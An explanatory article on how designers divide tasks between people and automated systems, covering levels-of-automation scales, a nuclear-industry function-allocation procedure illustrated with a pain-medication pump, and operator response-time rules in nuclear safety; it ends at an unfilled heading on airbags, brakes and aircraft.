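# When to give a task wholly to people or wholly to a computer, and the dangers of too much control by either

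## What full human control and full computer control mean

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Designers of automated systems must decide how much of the work the machine does, and the machine's share varies widely among familiar devices. An airbag inflates on a signal from its crash sensors, without any action by the driver. A piano makes no sound until someone plays it, and the player chooses every note. In an elevator, the passenger picks the floor, while the control system moves the car and keeps the doors shut until it reaches a landing.

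Under full human control, a person makes every decision and takes every action in a task, as a pianist does when playing. A computer may inform or train that person, as a practice app does, but it does not act in the task itself. Under full computer control, a computer decides and acts without a person approving or steering each action, as an airbag does. Either can be the right design, but either can be taken too far. Excessive automation is computer control that goes beyond what the design can do safely, or beyond what people can understand, correct or take over. Excessive human control is freedom of action that lets a foreseeable and preventable mistake cause serious harm, as when a car starts for a drunk driver. Full control need not be excessive, as a well-tested airbag shows, and a vehicle can have too much automation even while a person holds the steering wheel.

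Most systems, like the elevator and unlike the airbag or the piano, combine human and computer control. Researchers have looked for a good way to describe this mixture for seventy years.

### From a list to a ladder

Engineers use the term function allocation for the design step of assigning each part of a system's work to people, to computers or to both. Research on it began with air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report, written with nine other authors, on how people and machines might divide the work of a future air navigation system. The report included a list of 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends the list. Six of the statements describe what people do well: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large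 amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The other five describe what machines do well: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes computation), and doing many different things at once.

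Read literally, the list means that a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better. One problem with this rule is that the comparison goes out of date. Fitts's group expected this, and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would later build. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the 11 statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents gave detection, perception and long-term memory to the machines. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured performance, and it is now more than a decade old.

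Other objections would stand even if someone updated the list every year. The list gives no guidance on tasks that people and computers both do well, or that neither does well. Some researchers, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argue that giving a task to a computer changes what the remaining human job demands, which creates weaknesses that nobody had compared beforehand. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list captures the main regularity of automation, that engineers automate a function when the machine outperforms the person. But they defend the list as a theory that explains allocation decisions already made. They say it is not meant to guide engineering decisions, which concedes a good deal to the critics because designers want guidance.

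The list also assigns each function to either the person or the computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance, gives a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person decides and does everything without the computer's help. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

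The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small but matters a great deal, because at level 6 the operator's silence counts as consent. If the operator has turned away to answer a telephone, the action waits at level 5 until the operator comes back, but goes ahead at level 6.

Similar scales are now used far outside undersea work. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. There are also scales for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of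 agents that organisations build for internal use, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts these five levels.

Sheridan himself had doubts about this success, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), quotes that remark and a 2012 conclusion by the US Defense Science Board that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

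### Four stages in one device

One weakness of a single scale of automation is that a device may be at several levels at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

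Satellite navigation in a car shows that the stages of a single task can be automated to different degrees. The driver enters a destination, and the device finds the car's position and collects traffic reports, so the first stage is almost wholly automatic. The second stage is too, since software works out possible routes and how long each will take. In the third stage, as Shneiderman (2022) describes it in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, the device offers a few routes and the driver picks the shorter or more scenic one. This is level 3 on the ten-level scale, where the computer narrows the selection down to a few. The fourth stage is driving the route, which is at level 1 if the driver does all the steering and braking.

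An average of those four levels would be useless to a designer. Mistakes in collecting traffic reports delay the driver by some minutes, but the same rate of mistakes in steering would kill people, so the two stages need separate decisions. In an airbag, all four stages run automatically, so a single high number describes it well enough.

Shneiderman thinks the four stages leave the main fault in place because they still imply that full automation is the goal. That reading doesn't fit the paper well. Parasuraman and his co-authors offer their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate "and to what extent", and they warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Shneiderman's criticism of the scale's shape is stronger. A designer who thinks in terms of a single line from human to computer control will assume that more automation always means less control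 for the user.

### Shneiderman's map

His alternative plots human control from low to high on the vertical axis and automation from low to high on the horizontal axis, so a system can be high on both. Systems in the four quadrants differ greatly.

| Quarter | Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | High | High | Elevator, phone camera |
| Lower right | Low | High | Airbag, anti-lock brakes, pacemaker |
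| Upper left | High | Low | Piano, bicycle, baking |
| Lower left | Low | Low | Clock, mousetrap, land mine |

Shneiderman wants most designers to aim for the upper right, above all for complex and poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary. The lower right suits well-understood, predictable tasks and those that require action faster than a person can manage. He keeps the upper left for activities that people do for their own sake and in which they want to master a skill. The lower left contains simple devices, some of them deadly, such as land mines. The same product can have a version in each quarter, as Shneiderman shows with a pump for pain medicine.

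Two danger regions lie along the edges. Excessive automation is at the far right, and Shneiderman's main example is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which pilots had no training in overriding. Excessive human control is along the top, and his examples are mostly remedies for it, such as ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol and train controls that prevent an engineer from taking a curve too fast.

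Shneiderman separates excessive autonomy from a legitimate region for rapid action, where he places airbags and pacemakers on condition that their makers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor their performance in use. Later writers have not always kept this distinction. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) equates excessive autonomy with the whole lower right quarter, where automation is high and human control is low, which would make every airbag and pacemaker a design error. Shneiderman's version is better because an automatic system is bad when it does something wrong or conceals something, and low human control alone does not establish either.

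A reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) understood the map differently again, as a call for the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. This is a reasonable summary of the upper right quarter, but it reintroduces a trade-off because it implies that, past some point, more automation reduces supervision.

### Where more automation leaves control intact

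Shneiderman's central claim is that high automation and high human control can go together. A phone camera is an example. The photographer chooses the composition, the zoom and the moment, while the software sets the aperture, colour balance and focus, and compensates for a shaking hand. If the software focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can move the focus by tapping the person's face on the screen. This photographer gives up little of value compared with someone using a fully manual camera, and gets the intended picture more often.

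The camera works this way because its automation and its user mostly control different things. Where they control the same thing, as with focus, the user can override the computer by cancelling or replacing its action. People and computers can also divide control by timescale. Shneiderman's 2022 essay gives the example of the Mars rovers, which steer around obstacles by themselves while controllers on Earth choose the longer-term destinations. Making the rovers better at avoiding obstacles does not reduce the controllers' power to choose where they go.

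Shneiderman's own airbag example shows the limit of the claim. *Human Centered AI by Ben Shneiderman*, a review of his later book, notes that an airbag opens in a fraction of a second, and Shneiderman says that such devices leave no time for human intervention. An extra button would give the driver no control over the inflation, because the driver could never press it in time. People do control airbags in a wider sense, since engineers set the threshold for firing and regulators can order a recall, but they act from outside the car, months or years before or after the crash. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) requires that people keep ultimate authority over AI systems they work with, and a device this fast could meet that requirement only in this remote way.

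Interlocks, which Shneiderman recommends, are a second exception. An interlock is a device or program rule that blocks an action until stated conditions are met. The one on a self-cleaning oven protects the cook by keeping the door locked while the inside is above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. So his remedy for excessive human control is often automation that reduces human control, even though he says designers need not give up one to get the other.

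Experimental evidence suggests that the trade-off also holds when a person and a machine steer the same movement at once. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), researchers varied a robot's assistance across five settings from 0 to 1. They measured the length of the robot's path, where shorter was better, and asked users to rate how much in control they felt on a five-point scale. The paths grew longer as the feeling of control rose. Some of the higher assistance settings produced nearly optimal paths with ratings above the neutral point of 3, so good design can soften the conflict. However, the study measured how much control users felt, not how much they had, and it tested only one kind of device.

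Together, these cases support a narrower claim than Shneiderman's. More automation need not reduce human control over a whole system, as long as people keep control of the functions they care about and have time to use their overrides. But within a single function at a single moment, giving the computer more control usually leaves the person with less.

### Missing measures

Another weakness of the map, which Shneiderman admits, is that neither axis had an objective measure when he drew it. He placed each device by his own judgment and listed objective measures as a direction for research. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is sympathetic to his framework but describes it as programmatic, not mechanistic. The framework sets a goal for designers but doesn't explain how a person keeps control.

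The number of controls on a device is not a good measure of how much control its user has. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (2023) sketches a curve on which adding controls at first gives users more power over the result, until there are so many that users are overwhelmed and the gain levels off or reverses. The curve is a conjecture with no data behind it, but it is plausible to anyone who has struggled with an office printer's settings menu.

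Attempts at measurement have begun. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores a system from 0 to 1 on three scales and keeps only the highest score:

A = max(A_decision, A_override, A_detection)

The first term is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. The second rises as it becomes harder for people to override the system, and the third rises as failures take longer to detect. Taking the maximum makes sense for estimating risk, since one bad gap can be enough to cause harm, but it doesn't work as a position on Shneiderman's map. An automatic system that people can override perfectly and whose failures are detected at once scores 1, 0 and 0, so A is 1. An airbag, which also acts automatically but which nobody can override, gets 1 too. An average, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would give the first system about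 0.33 and the airbag at least 0.67, but it would still combine two axes into one number.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) comes closer to a two-axis measure. It piloted a method that rates software agents from their code, without running them, and gives separate scores for the impact an agent can have and the oversight built around it. The method is inexpensive and avoids the risks of a live test. However, code can show only that a program asks for approval, not whether the person who clicks "approve" has read the request. Researchers have to observe people to learn that. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied drivers of partly automated cars, using behaviour records and questionnaires to test how well objective measures match the drivers' own experience of control.

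None of these methods yet gives a common scale for comparing an elevator, a car and a software agent. A designer therefore cannot use the map to find the point at which automation becomes excessive, and has to make the argument for each function separately.

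## Dividing a system into functions and asking who should perform each

To argue for each function separately, a designer needs a list of the functions and an orderly way to work through it. One of the most detailed procedures is *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (NUREG/CR-3331), which Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. They thought designers rarely made a deliberate choice about who should perform each function. An earlier study by the same firm had searched the literature for military projects that allocated functions systematically across a whole system, as Defense Department rules required, and found none. Designers tended to automate whatever was easiest, and often left operators with the most burdensome tasks.

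The procedure was meant for control rooms but was expected to work in other complex settings with minor additions. A simple example is a pump for pain medicine, which patients use after surgery, during severe cancer or in hospice care. Shneiderman sketches four versions. The simplest is a drip bag that regularly delivers a fixed amount of morphine. A more automated pump selects the doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. In the third version, the patient squeezes a trigger to get medicine. To prevent overdoses, an interlock blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and another limit caps the total dose over one to four hours. The fourth version keeps the trigger and overdose protection, and adds sensors and machine learning that fit the dose to the patient and the disease. It also explains the limits to the patient,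 and staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps at once.

The lockout sets the minimum time between doses, while the total limit caps the amount a patient can receive over a longer period. With a six-minute lockout, a patient who pressed at every opportunity could take about 10 doses an hour, or 40 in four hours. A ten-minute lockout would reduce the four-hour total to 24. If even 24 doses are too many for a frail patient, only the total limit prevents an overdose.

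### Listing states and functions

The design team starts with the states the system can be in. In operating states the system runs steadily, as when a reactor is producing power. Transition states lie between operating states, and failure states follow when a part breaks or someone makes a control error. The team needs all three because control is meant to hold the system in a steady state, move it safely to another, and limit the damage when something fails.

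The pump's operating states include ready, delivering and locked out. Transitions occur when a nurse loads a new bag, a doctor changes the prescription, or a porter unplugs the pump to move the patient to another ward. Failures include a dead battery, a blocked tube and a sensor that has slipped off. It is also a failure if a visitor presses the trigger for a sleeping patient, even though every part of the pump is working.

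Next, the team makes a table of the system's parts against its states and notes in each cell what needs controlling. It then groups closely related cells into functions. It defines each function by its product, which can be a material such as steam or information such as a report to the manager of the electricity grid. A list of parts can't replace a list of functions, because one part can serve several. For example, a reactor's feedwater system helps both to make steam and to cool the core. In the pump, the trigger produces a request for medicine, and the clock produces information about whether enough time has passed. The team can assign these two functions to different parties, even though the trigger and clock are in the same box.

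Pulliam and colleagues admit that a team can divide most systems in more than one way, and they recommend whichever division is most useful for making decisions. They disagree with theorists who want designers to define functions in the abstract before thinking about equipment. They argue that people imagine new systems by adapting old ones, so a team may as well propose a rough engineering solution first and then ask who should control it. The team therefore makes three linked proposals for each function: one for the equipment, one for the allocation, and one for the staff and training that the allocation requires. If one fails, the team may have to reconsider the others.

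### Scoring the person and the machine separately

For each function, the team separately estimates how well a person and a machine would perform it, because both may do it well or both may do it badly. For example, both can sort objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values.

The two estimates place the function on a square, where human performance improves from left to right and machine performance from bottom to top. Functions that people cannot perform acceptably fall in a strip down the left edge and normally go to the machine. Those that machines cannot perform acceptably fall in a strip along the bottom and normally go to people. In the rest of the square both would be acceptable, but the machine is clearly better towards the upper left and the person towards the lower right. In a band along the diagonal between these two areas, they are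 about equally good, so the team can decide by cost, the workers' preferences or experience with proven designs.

The two strips cross in the bottom left corner, where neither the person nor the machine performs acceptably. Fitts's list does not address this case. In the 1983 procedure, the team has to split the function, redefine it or find another engineering solution, and should keep it unchanged only as a last resort. Pulliam and colleagues say that flying an aircraft belonged in this corner in the early days of aviation.

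The pump's whole job, keeping a patient comfortable without an overdose, belongs there too. A patient can feel the pain but might take too much morphine to relieve it. A pump can measure doses and minutes exactly, but Shneiderman says of the sensor-driven version that body sensors do not assess the pain the patient perceives. A nurse at every bedside could do the job, but few hospitals could afford that, so the team has to split it.

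Pulliam and colleagues deliberately put no numbers on either axis. Each score combines many qualities that nobody could measure, so specialists place a function on the square by judgment. Where data on errors exist, a numerical comparison can correct their judgment. Without such data, the square mainly makes the team estimate the machine's weaknesses as well as the person's.

### The questions in order

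The team now asks a fixed series of questions about each function, considering firm constraints before preferences. It first asks whether automation is mandatory, which it is if the surroundings would injure a person, if the task demands more speed or capacity than people have, or if the law or a safety policy requires it. The team then checks whether automation is feasible. Automation is not feasible if engineers don't know how to do it, or if the cost, delivery time or reliability would be unacceptable. If a function must be automated but can't be, the team sends it back to be split or redesigned.

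Enforcing the pump's lockout passes both checks, because safety requires a limit that does not depend on the self-restraint of someone in pain, and a clock and a counter are enough to apply it. The pump as a whole does not pass both. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, applies the same two checks to whole systems and concludes that designers must divide the work if a system fails either one. Pulliam and colleagues also begin with the whole system, then repeat the checks on smaller and smaller parts.

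If automation is not mandatory, the team asks whether human action is mandatory. A law or a labour agreement may require it, and people must keep basic decisions such as whether the system runs. Human action is also mandatory where automation is infeasible, which is why the patient has to ask for each dose. The team must then check that the person can do the task. Most adults can squeeze a trigger when they are in pain, but an infant cannot, and a confused patient may not understand what the trigger does. For those patients, the function is back in the bottom left corner, and the hospital needs another design.

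For many functions, these questions don't force an answer. The team breaks those functions into eight kinds of activity: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting, deciding, storing and retrieving information, responding, and controlling. If parts of a function need different treatment, the team splits it again. For example, the team would split "deal with a blocked tube" because the pump can sense the rise in pressure and sound an alarm, but a nurse has to clear the tube.

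After this analysis, the team asks whether a machine is clearly preferable for a function and, if not, whether a person is. A machine is better at delivering an exact volume of liquid. A hospital might prefer to have a nurse, supported by sensor readings, judge whether a drowsy patient is merely tired or has had too much morphine. If neither is clearly better at the whole function, the team can divide the activities within it. In Shneiderman's fourth design, for example, software could adjust the dose within limits that a doctor has set.

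The next question is whether a person should keep a task in order to stay informed. Operators control a plant using a mental model, their understanding of how the plant works and what state it is in. Operators who make the decisions have to keep this model up to date, while those who only watch learn more slowly and their attention may lag. The team therefore looks for tasks that people and machines would both do well, and gives some of them to the operators, who are present and paid anyway. The operators must have time for these tasks, which should be neither too difficult nor so trivial that they are demeaning. The team also reviews what it has already automated, and returns some tasks to the operators if they would otherwise lose track of the plant.

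A pump that delivers pain medication on a hospital ward can record every dose without help. A nurse could still read the total on each round and compare it with the patient's own account of the pain. This would add little data, but the nurse, who may have to step in, would know how the patient is doing. If nurses only copied the total onto a form that nobody read, the task would be too trivial to give them.

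The team allocates any remaining functions by cost, consistency or preference. It then decides what automatic support the human tasks need, including what happens if the person does nothing, and what part people keep in the automated ones. Shneiderman does not divide the pump's work function by function, but his descriptions and the 1983 questions lead to a division like this:

| Function | Performed by | Deciding reason |
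|---|---|---|
| Set the drug, dose, lockout and total limit | Hospital | A qualified prescriber must take responsibility |
| Ask for a dose | Patient | Sensors do not assess perceived pain |
| Enforce the lockout and total limit | Pump | Safety requires a limit that the patient cannot waive |
| Deliver the dose | Pump | A machine measures more exactly |
| Adjust the dose within set bounds | Pump, with hospital review | Software can combine many readings, but may be wrong |
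| Detect a power failure or blocked tube | Pump | The watch must be continuous |
| Respond to an alarm or a drowsy patient | Hospital | The patient needs judgment and physical help |
| Compare total doses with reported pain | Hospital | The task keeps staff informed |

The third row seems to break another of the procedure's rules, that people should be able to override automatic control. Pulliam and colleagues make an exception for safety features that operators cannot fully control. They count these features as under human control, exercised by the people who designed them or set the policy. The pump fits that description better than an airbag does, because a doctor chose this patient's limits and can change them the same afternoon.

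### Testing the allocation

So far the allocation is only a hypothesis. The team reaches it quickly, spending a few minutes on each function and accepting its best first judgment. It then turns strict and applies six tests:

1. Can people carry out the mental and physical steps assigned to them?
2. Can they still do so given the stress, the length of the shift, the surroundings and the way the work is organised?
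3. Is the balance between spending on equipment and spending on people acceptable?
4. Will there be enough staff, with adequate training and procedures?
5. Will they know enough about the state of the system?
6. Will the job satisfy them?

When a function fails a test, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may split the function, change the equipment, or revise the staffing and training. The third test includes a warning that when money runs short, managers tend to cut training and simulators before equipment, leaving a design that relies on skills the operators never acquired.

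For several of the tests, the team examines each function alone and then all of them together in each state of the system. A nurse can easily respond to one pump that has lost power. But if the power fails across the hospital, hundreds of pumps may sound their alarms at once. The nurses could not respond to them all, so the allocation would fail even though each function passed on its own. Backup batteries would solve this problem more cheaply than extra nurses, so the team should change the equipment and keep the allocation.

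Pulliam and colleagues tried part of the method on the ventilation system of an imaginary plant, which they assembled from real American designs. A panel applied the three tests that suit an existing control room to five functions and found no significant problem in eight of the 15 resulting judgments. The panel wanted a computer to take over decoding alarms for one function, but for another it wanted operators to intervene more often, because they did not understand how the cooling behaved. A plant engineer disagreed about the alarms, saying their number was normal for the industry.

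The trial shows that a panel can use the tests to find specific faults, but not that plants designed by this method are safer. The panel also had no standard for how bad an allocation must be to be unacceptable. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, reports that later guidance built on the procedure, including a 17-step method from the Electric Power Research Institute, but that few real-world uses are public. He adds that the procedure suits new plants better than old ones, where the products that suppliers offer already limit the choice.

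### How automation changes the remaining work

The main objection to function allocation, which critics also raise against Fitts's list, is that automating a task changes the work left to people. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who are the best-known critics to make this objection, point to the new work of supervising the computer and coordinating with it. Kovesdi lists a related criticism, the leftover problem, in which designers automate what the technology allows and leave the rest to people.

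Pulliam and colleagues give an example of how this causes harm. An automatic device keeps a set water level in a reactor's pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the pressure of the coolant. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost water from reserves, so the level looks normal and the operator may notice nothing. When an alarm eventually sounds, the operator tries to draw more water from the reserves, without realising that they are empty. The device did its task correctly, but an operator who had been topping up the water by hand could have noticed the leak much earlier.

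The pump poses a similar problem. A patient who becomes too drowsy to squeeze the trigger gets no more morphine, so requiring the patient to ask for each dose is also a safeguard. The table above omits this safeguard because nobody assigned it. Switching to the pump that selects doses from sensor readings would remove the trigger and therefore the safeguard. Nurses would then have to watch for excessive sedation, which the patient's own drowsiness used to limit. The new pump may select better doses on average and still make the nurses' job harder.

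Pulliam and colleagues agree that each new system creates some human tasks while relieving people of others, and brings new possibilities for error. They reply that the team must repeat the allocation with every redesign and throughout the life of the system, and that the test of whether people know enough about the system should identify cases like the pressuriser.

This reply is good but limited, because the early tests take place on paper, where specialists predict how a future crew will run an unbuilt plant. A team could repeat such tests many times without thinking of the drowsy patient. Later rounds need observation, which some of the newer methods that Kovesdi describes provide. In cognitive task analysis, researchers ask operators how they made important decisions during real incidents. In simulator trials, designers watch operators perform realistic tasks with a prototype. In another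 method, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts map the commands and feedback between people, machines and the organisation, and look for commands that would be unsafe.

Given this objection, a designer cannot settle an allocation once and for all from a table of what people and computers each do well. The designer still has to allocate functions, because even one who refuses to choose will deliver a pump that either has a trigger or doesn't.

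### Methods since 1983

Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission returned to the subject in December 2025 to find out whether better methods had appeared. For *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), they screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. More than 39 per cent of these described purely qualitative methods, which divide work by descriptive criteria rather than measurements. Nearly 25 per cent described quantitative methods, often using models or simulations, and many of the rest combined the two. Quantitative methods first appeared about five years after qualitative ones, but the mix did not change significantly over time, with almost no correlation between a paper's date and its type of method (r = 0.04, p = 0.61).

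There was more agreement about how to keep people involved, which 111 of the 123 publications discussed. According to the reviewers, all 111 favoured moving tasks between person and machine as conditions change (dynamic allocation) over a fixed division. In one example, a person and a robot assemble a device together. If the person slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more of the tasks until the person's performance recovers. Most of the publications favoured letting the person decide when to reassign tasks, partly to avoid surprises.

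The publications also warned against automating everything that could be automated, and overwhelmingly recommended a moderate level, which the reviewers place at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That recommendation is too vague for a designer who has to choose between the two levels. A sleeping patient would get no morphine from a level 5 pump but could get some from a level 6 pump, which gives the dose unless the patient objects.

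These percentages reflect what researchers recommend, not how much safer each arrangement is. They are also rough, because the search had gaps. The reviewers set aside the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 hits, because including them would have made the work unmanageable. They name function allocation and levels of automation as examples of these broad topics. They recovered 44 relevant publications by checking reference lists. They left out research on driving, where people and machines often share control, because they considered it too different from running a nuclear plant.

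The most useful finding for designers in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* is that traditional methods divide work only between people and machines, while some new reactors rely on physical processes for part of it. In natural circulation, for example, cooling water moves over the fuel without a pump or an operator. The paper proposes including such features in the same allocation decision as people and computers. Similarly, a pain pump's reservoir could be made too small to hold a dangerous amount of morphine, so that neither the patient nor any software would have to enforce that limit. Human error could still defeat both safeguards. The paper points out that a valve left closed after maintenance can impair natural circulation, and a nurse could fill the small reservoir with morphine of the wrong strength.

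## Testing whether a person has time to act

Pulliam and colleagues make automation mandatory when a task demands more speed than people have. To find out whether it does, a designer compares the time before harm occurs with the time a person needs. A person can do the task only if

time before harm > time to detect + diagnose + decide + act + margin

Equipment also uses up some of the available time. An alarm takes a while to sound after a fault begins, and a brake or valve takes a while to work after someone operates it. The designer subtracts both delays from the time between the start of the fault and the harm to find how long the person has to act.

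At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about 42 metres before braking. If the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, as it might on a dry road, it needs another 55 metres to stop, for a total of 97 metres. If a stationary lorry comes into view 80 metres ahead, the driver must brake within the first 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds, to stop in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the lorry at about 55 km/h. An automatic brake that reacted in 0.3 seconds would stop the car after about 63 metres.

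If the lorry came into view at 120 metres, the driver would have 2.3 seconds, a margin of 0.8 seconds, which a one-second glance at a phone would use up. Braking late is still worthwhile, because a crash at 55 km/h does less damage than one at 100 km/h. Failing the test means the driver can't be the only protection.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

A driver with one hazard ahead and one pedal to press can diagnose the problem quickly. Operators in a reactor control room may face many alarms with several possible causes, so they need much longer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation allows for this in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, the safety systems must start automatically and keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human action. Operators must not be able to cancel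 a safety system that is responding correctly.

The rule assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and don't yet know what has happened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17*, the agency's staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000. The staff used these rough figures to rank research priorities and called the uncertainties in their analysis very large.

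The 30-minute rule is meant to make engineers build safety systems that are big enough, for example with enough cooling water in the tank that nobody has to refill it early on. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from timing operators, and adds that any measured time would depend on the event and the plant. The rule requires the designer to lengthen the time before harm, whereas in the driving example the lorry's position fixed that time.

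Suppose analysts estimate that operators will need 18 minutes after the first alarm to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. In the safety case, which is the documented argument that the plant is safe, the plant owner still cannot assume that they will act before minute 30, which leaves a margin of 12 minutes. Suppose also that the action takes five minutes and starts a safety system that isn't needed until minute 50. The operators would finish at minute 35, so the plant passes. If they need 40 minutes before they can act, they finish at minute 45 and the plant still passes, but with only five minutes to spare. ONR wants analysts to vary such estimates to find out whether a small delay would endanger the plant.

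British and other European regulators count the 30 minutes from different moments. In Britain the period begins when the control room shows the operators that a safety system is needed. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors* (2020), a set of common requirements from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, counts from the event that causes the fault. The two moments are often close together, but a slow leak might go on for ten minutes before an alarm sounds. The plant would then have to stay safe without operator action until minute 40 under the British rule, but only until minute 30 under the European one, which would leave the operators 20 minutes to work out what was wrong.

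Nobody should be able to switch off or turn down a safety system while a protection signal requires it, as operators at Three Mile Island did with emergency cooling in 1979. But an operator who spots trouble before the sensors do may start the system by hand, and may step in if it fails to work properly. Operators therefore need to know whether the system is working, and ONR asks for a clear and direct indication of this when a plant relies on them to support the system in the first 30 minutes.

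Both sets of rules allow exceptions. WENRA accepts earlier human action if the plant's owner can justify it and has written procedures for it that operators regularly practise in a full simulator. ONR expects new plants to follow the rule as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner of an older plant may argue that automation is not reasonably practicable, but must then show that the alarms are unmistakable, the actions are simple and the time available includes a margin.

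ONR also accepts shorter times for some work outside the control room, such as driving a crane. The driver is already controlling the load, the few possible faults are obvious, and the right response is always to stop. There is almost nothing to diagnose or decide, so most of the terms on the right-hand side of the test are close to zero. Other jobs outside the control room take longer than 30 minutes. If the control room has to send someone to a valve, the designer must allow 30 minutes for the diagnosis, plus time for the message, the walk and the work.

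### Setting times by the type of event

American engineers have tried to fit the time to the event. American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), usually known as ANS-58.8, is a standard for working out the minimum response times that designers should assume. Its figures appear in a paper by engineers at a South Korean nuclear design company, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*. They depend on how often engineers expect the event to happen at one reactor:

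| Expected frequency | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

A manipulation is a single step such as turning a switch. A rare accident that required four manipulations would take 29 minutes, which is close to the European figure. Rarer events get more time because operators know the procedures less well and are under more stress. The figures come from simulator measurements and are meant to cover 95 per cent of responses.

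The answer depends heavily on how engineers classify the event. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Under ANS-58.8, the operators would need 7 minutes if the break counts as a frequent event and 14 if it counts as an infrequent one. Designers of several Korean plants classed it as frequent but assumed 30 minutes anyway. The American design on which those plants were based classed it as infrequent, and the NRC let its designers count on the operators after 10 minutes, less than the standard's 14. Lee and colleagues think 30 minutes is too cautious here, because it makes the calculated leak last longer than a real one probably would. They add that someone would first have to verify that the American figures apply to Korean plants.

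In *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, a 1984 report for the NRC, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues examined an early draft of the standard and considered it inadequate because it treated reliability as a matter of time alone. Too little time may guarantee failure, but they wrote that "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation". For example, an operator with 20 minutes to act may spend all of them on the wrong problem because of a misleading gauge.

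In 1995 the NRC's independent advisers recommended against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because they could not review its technical basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, noted that nobody had resolved this concern. The NRC closed the issue that year without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with it. According to the American Nuclear Society (2024), the current edition of the standard covers validating and tracking the times as well as calculating them.

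Validation matters because an owner can make a plant pass the test on paper by adjusting the figure for either the time available or the time operators need. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a case of each. In one, engineers at the Prairie Island plant discovered in 1995 that an emergency water intake could not deliver enough water when the river was low. The owner planned to have operators shut off the less important cooling loads. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action.

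At the Salem plant, the owner changed the procedure for switching emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The new version gave the operators 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The owner had tested crews on a simulator, but it could not reproduce the failure of a key valve, the case that left them the least time. The analysis also left out mistakes that operators might plausibly make. So the owner lacked the figure needed for the test, which is how long the task takes when it is hardest.

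### Airbags, brakes and aircraft

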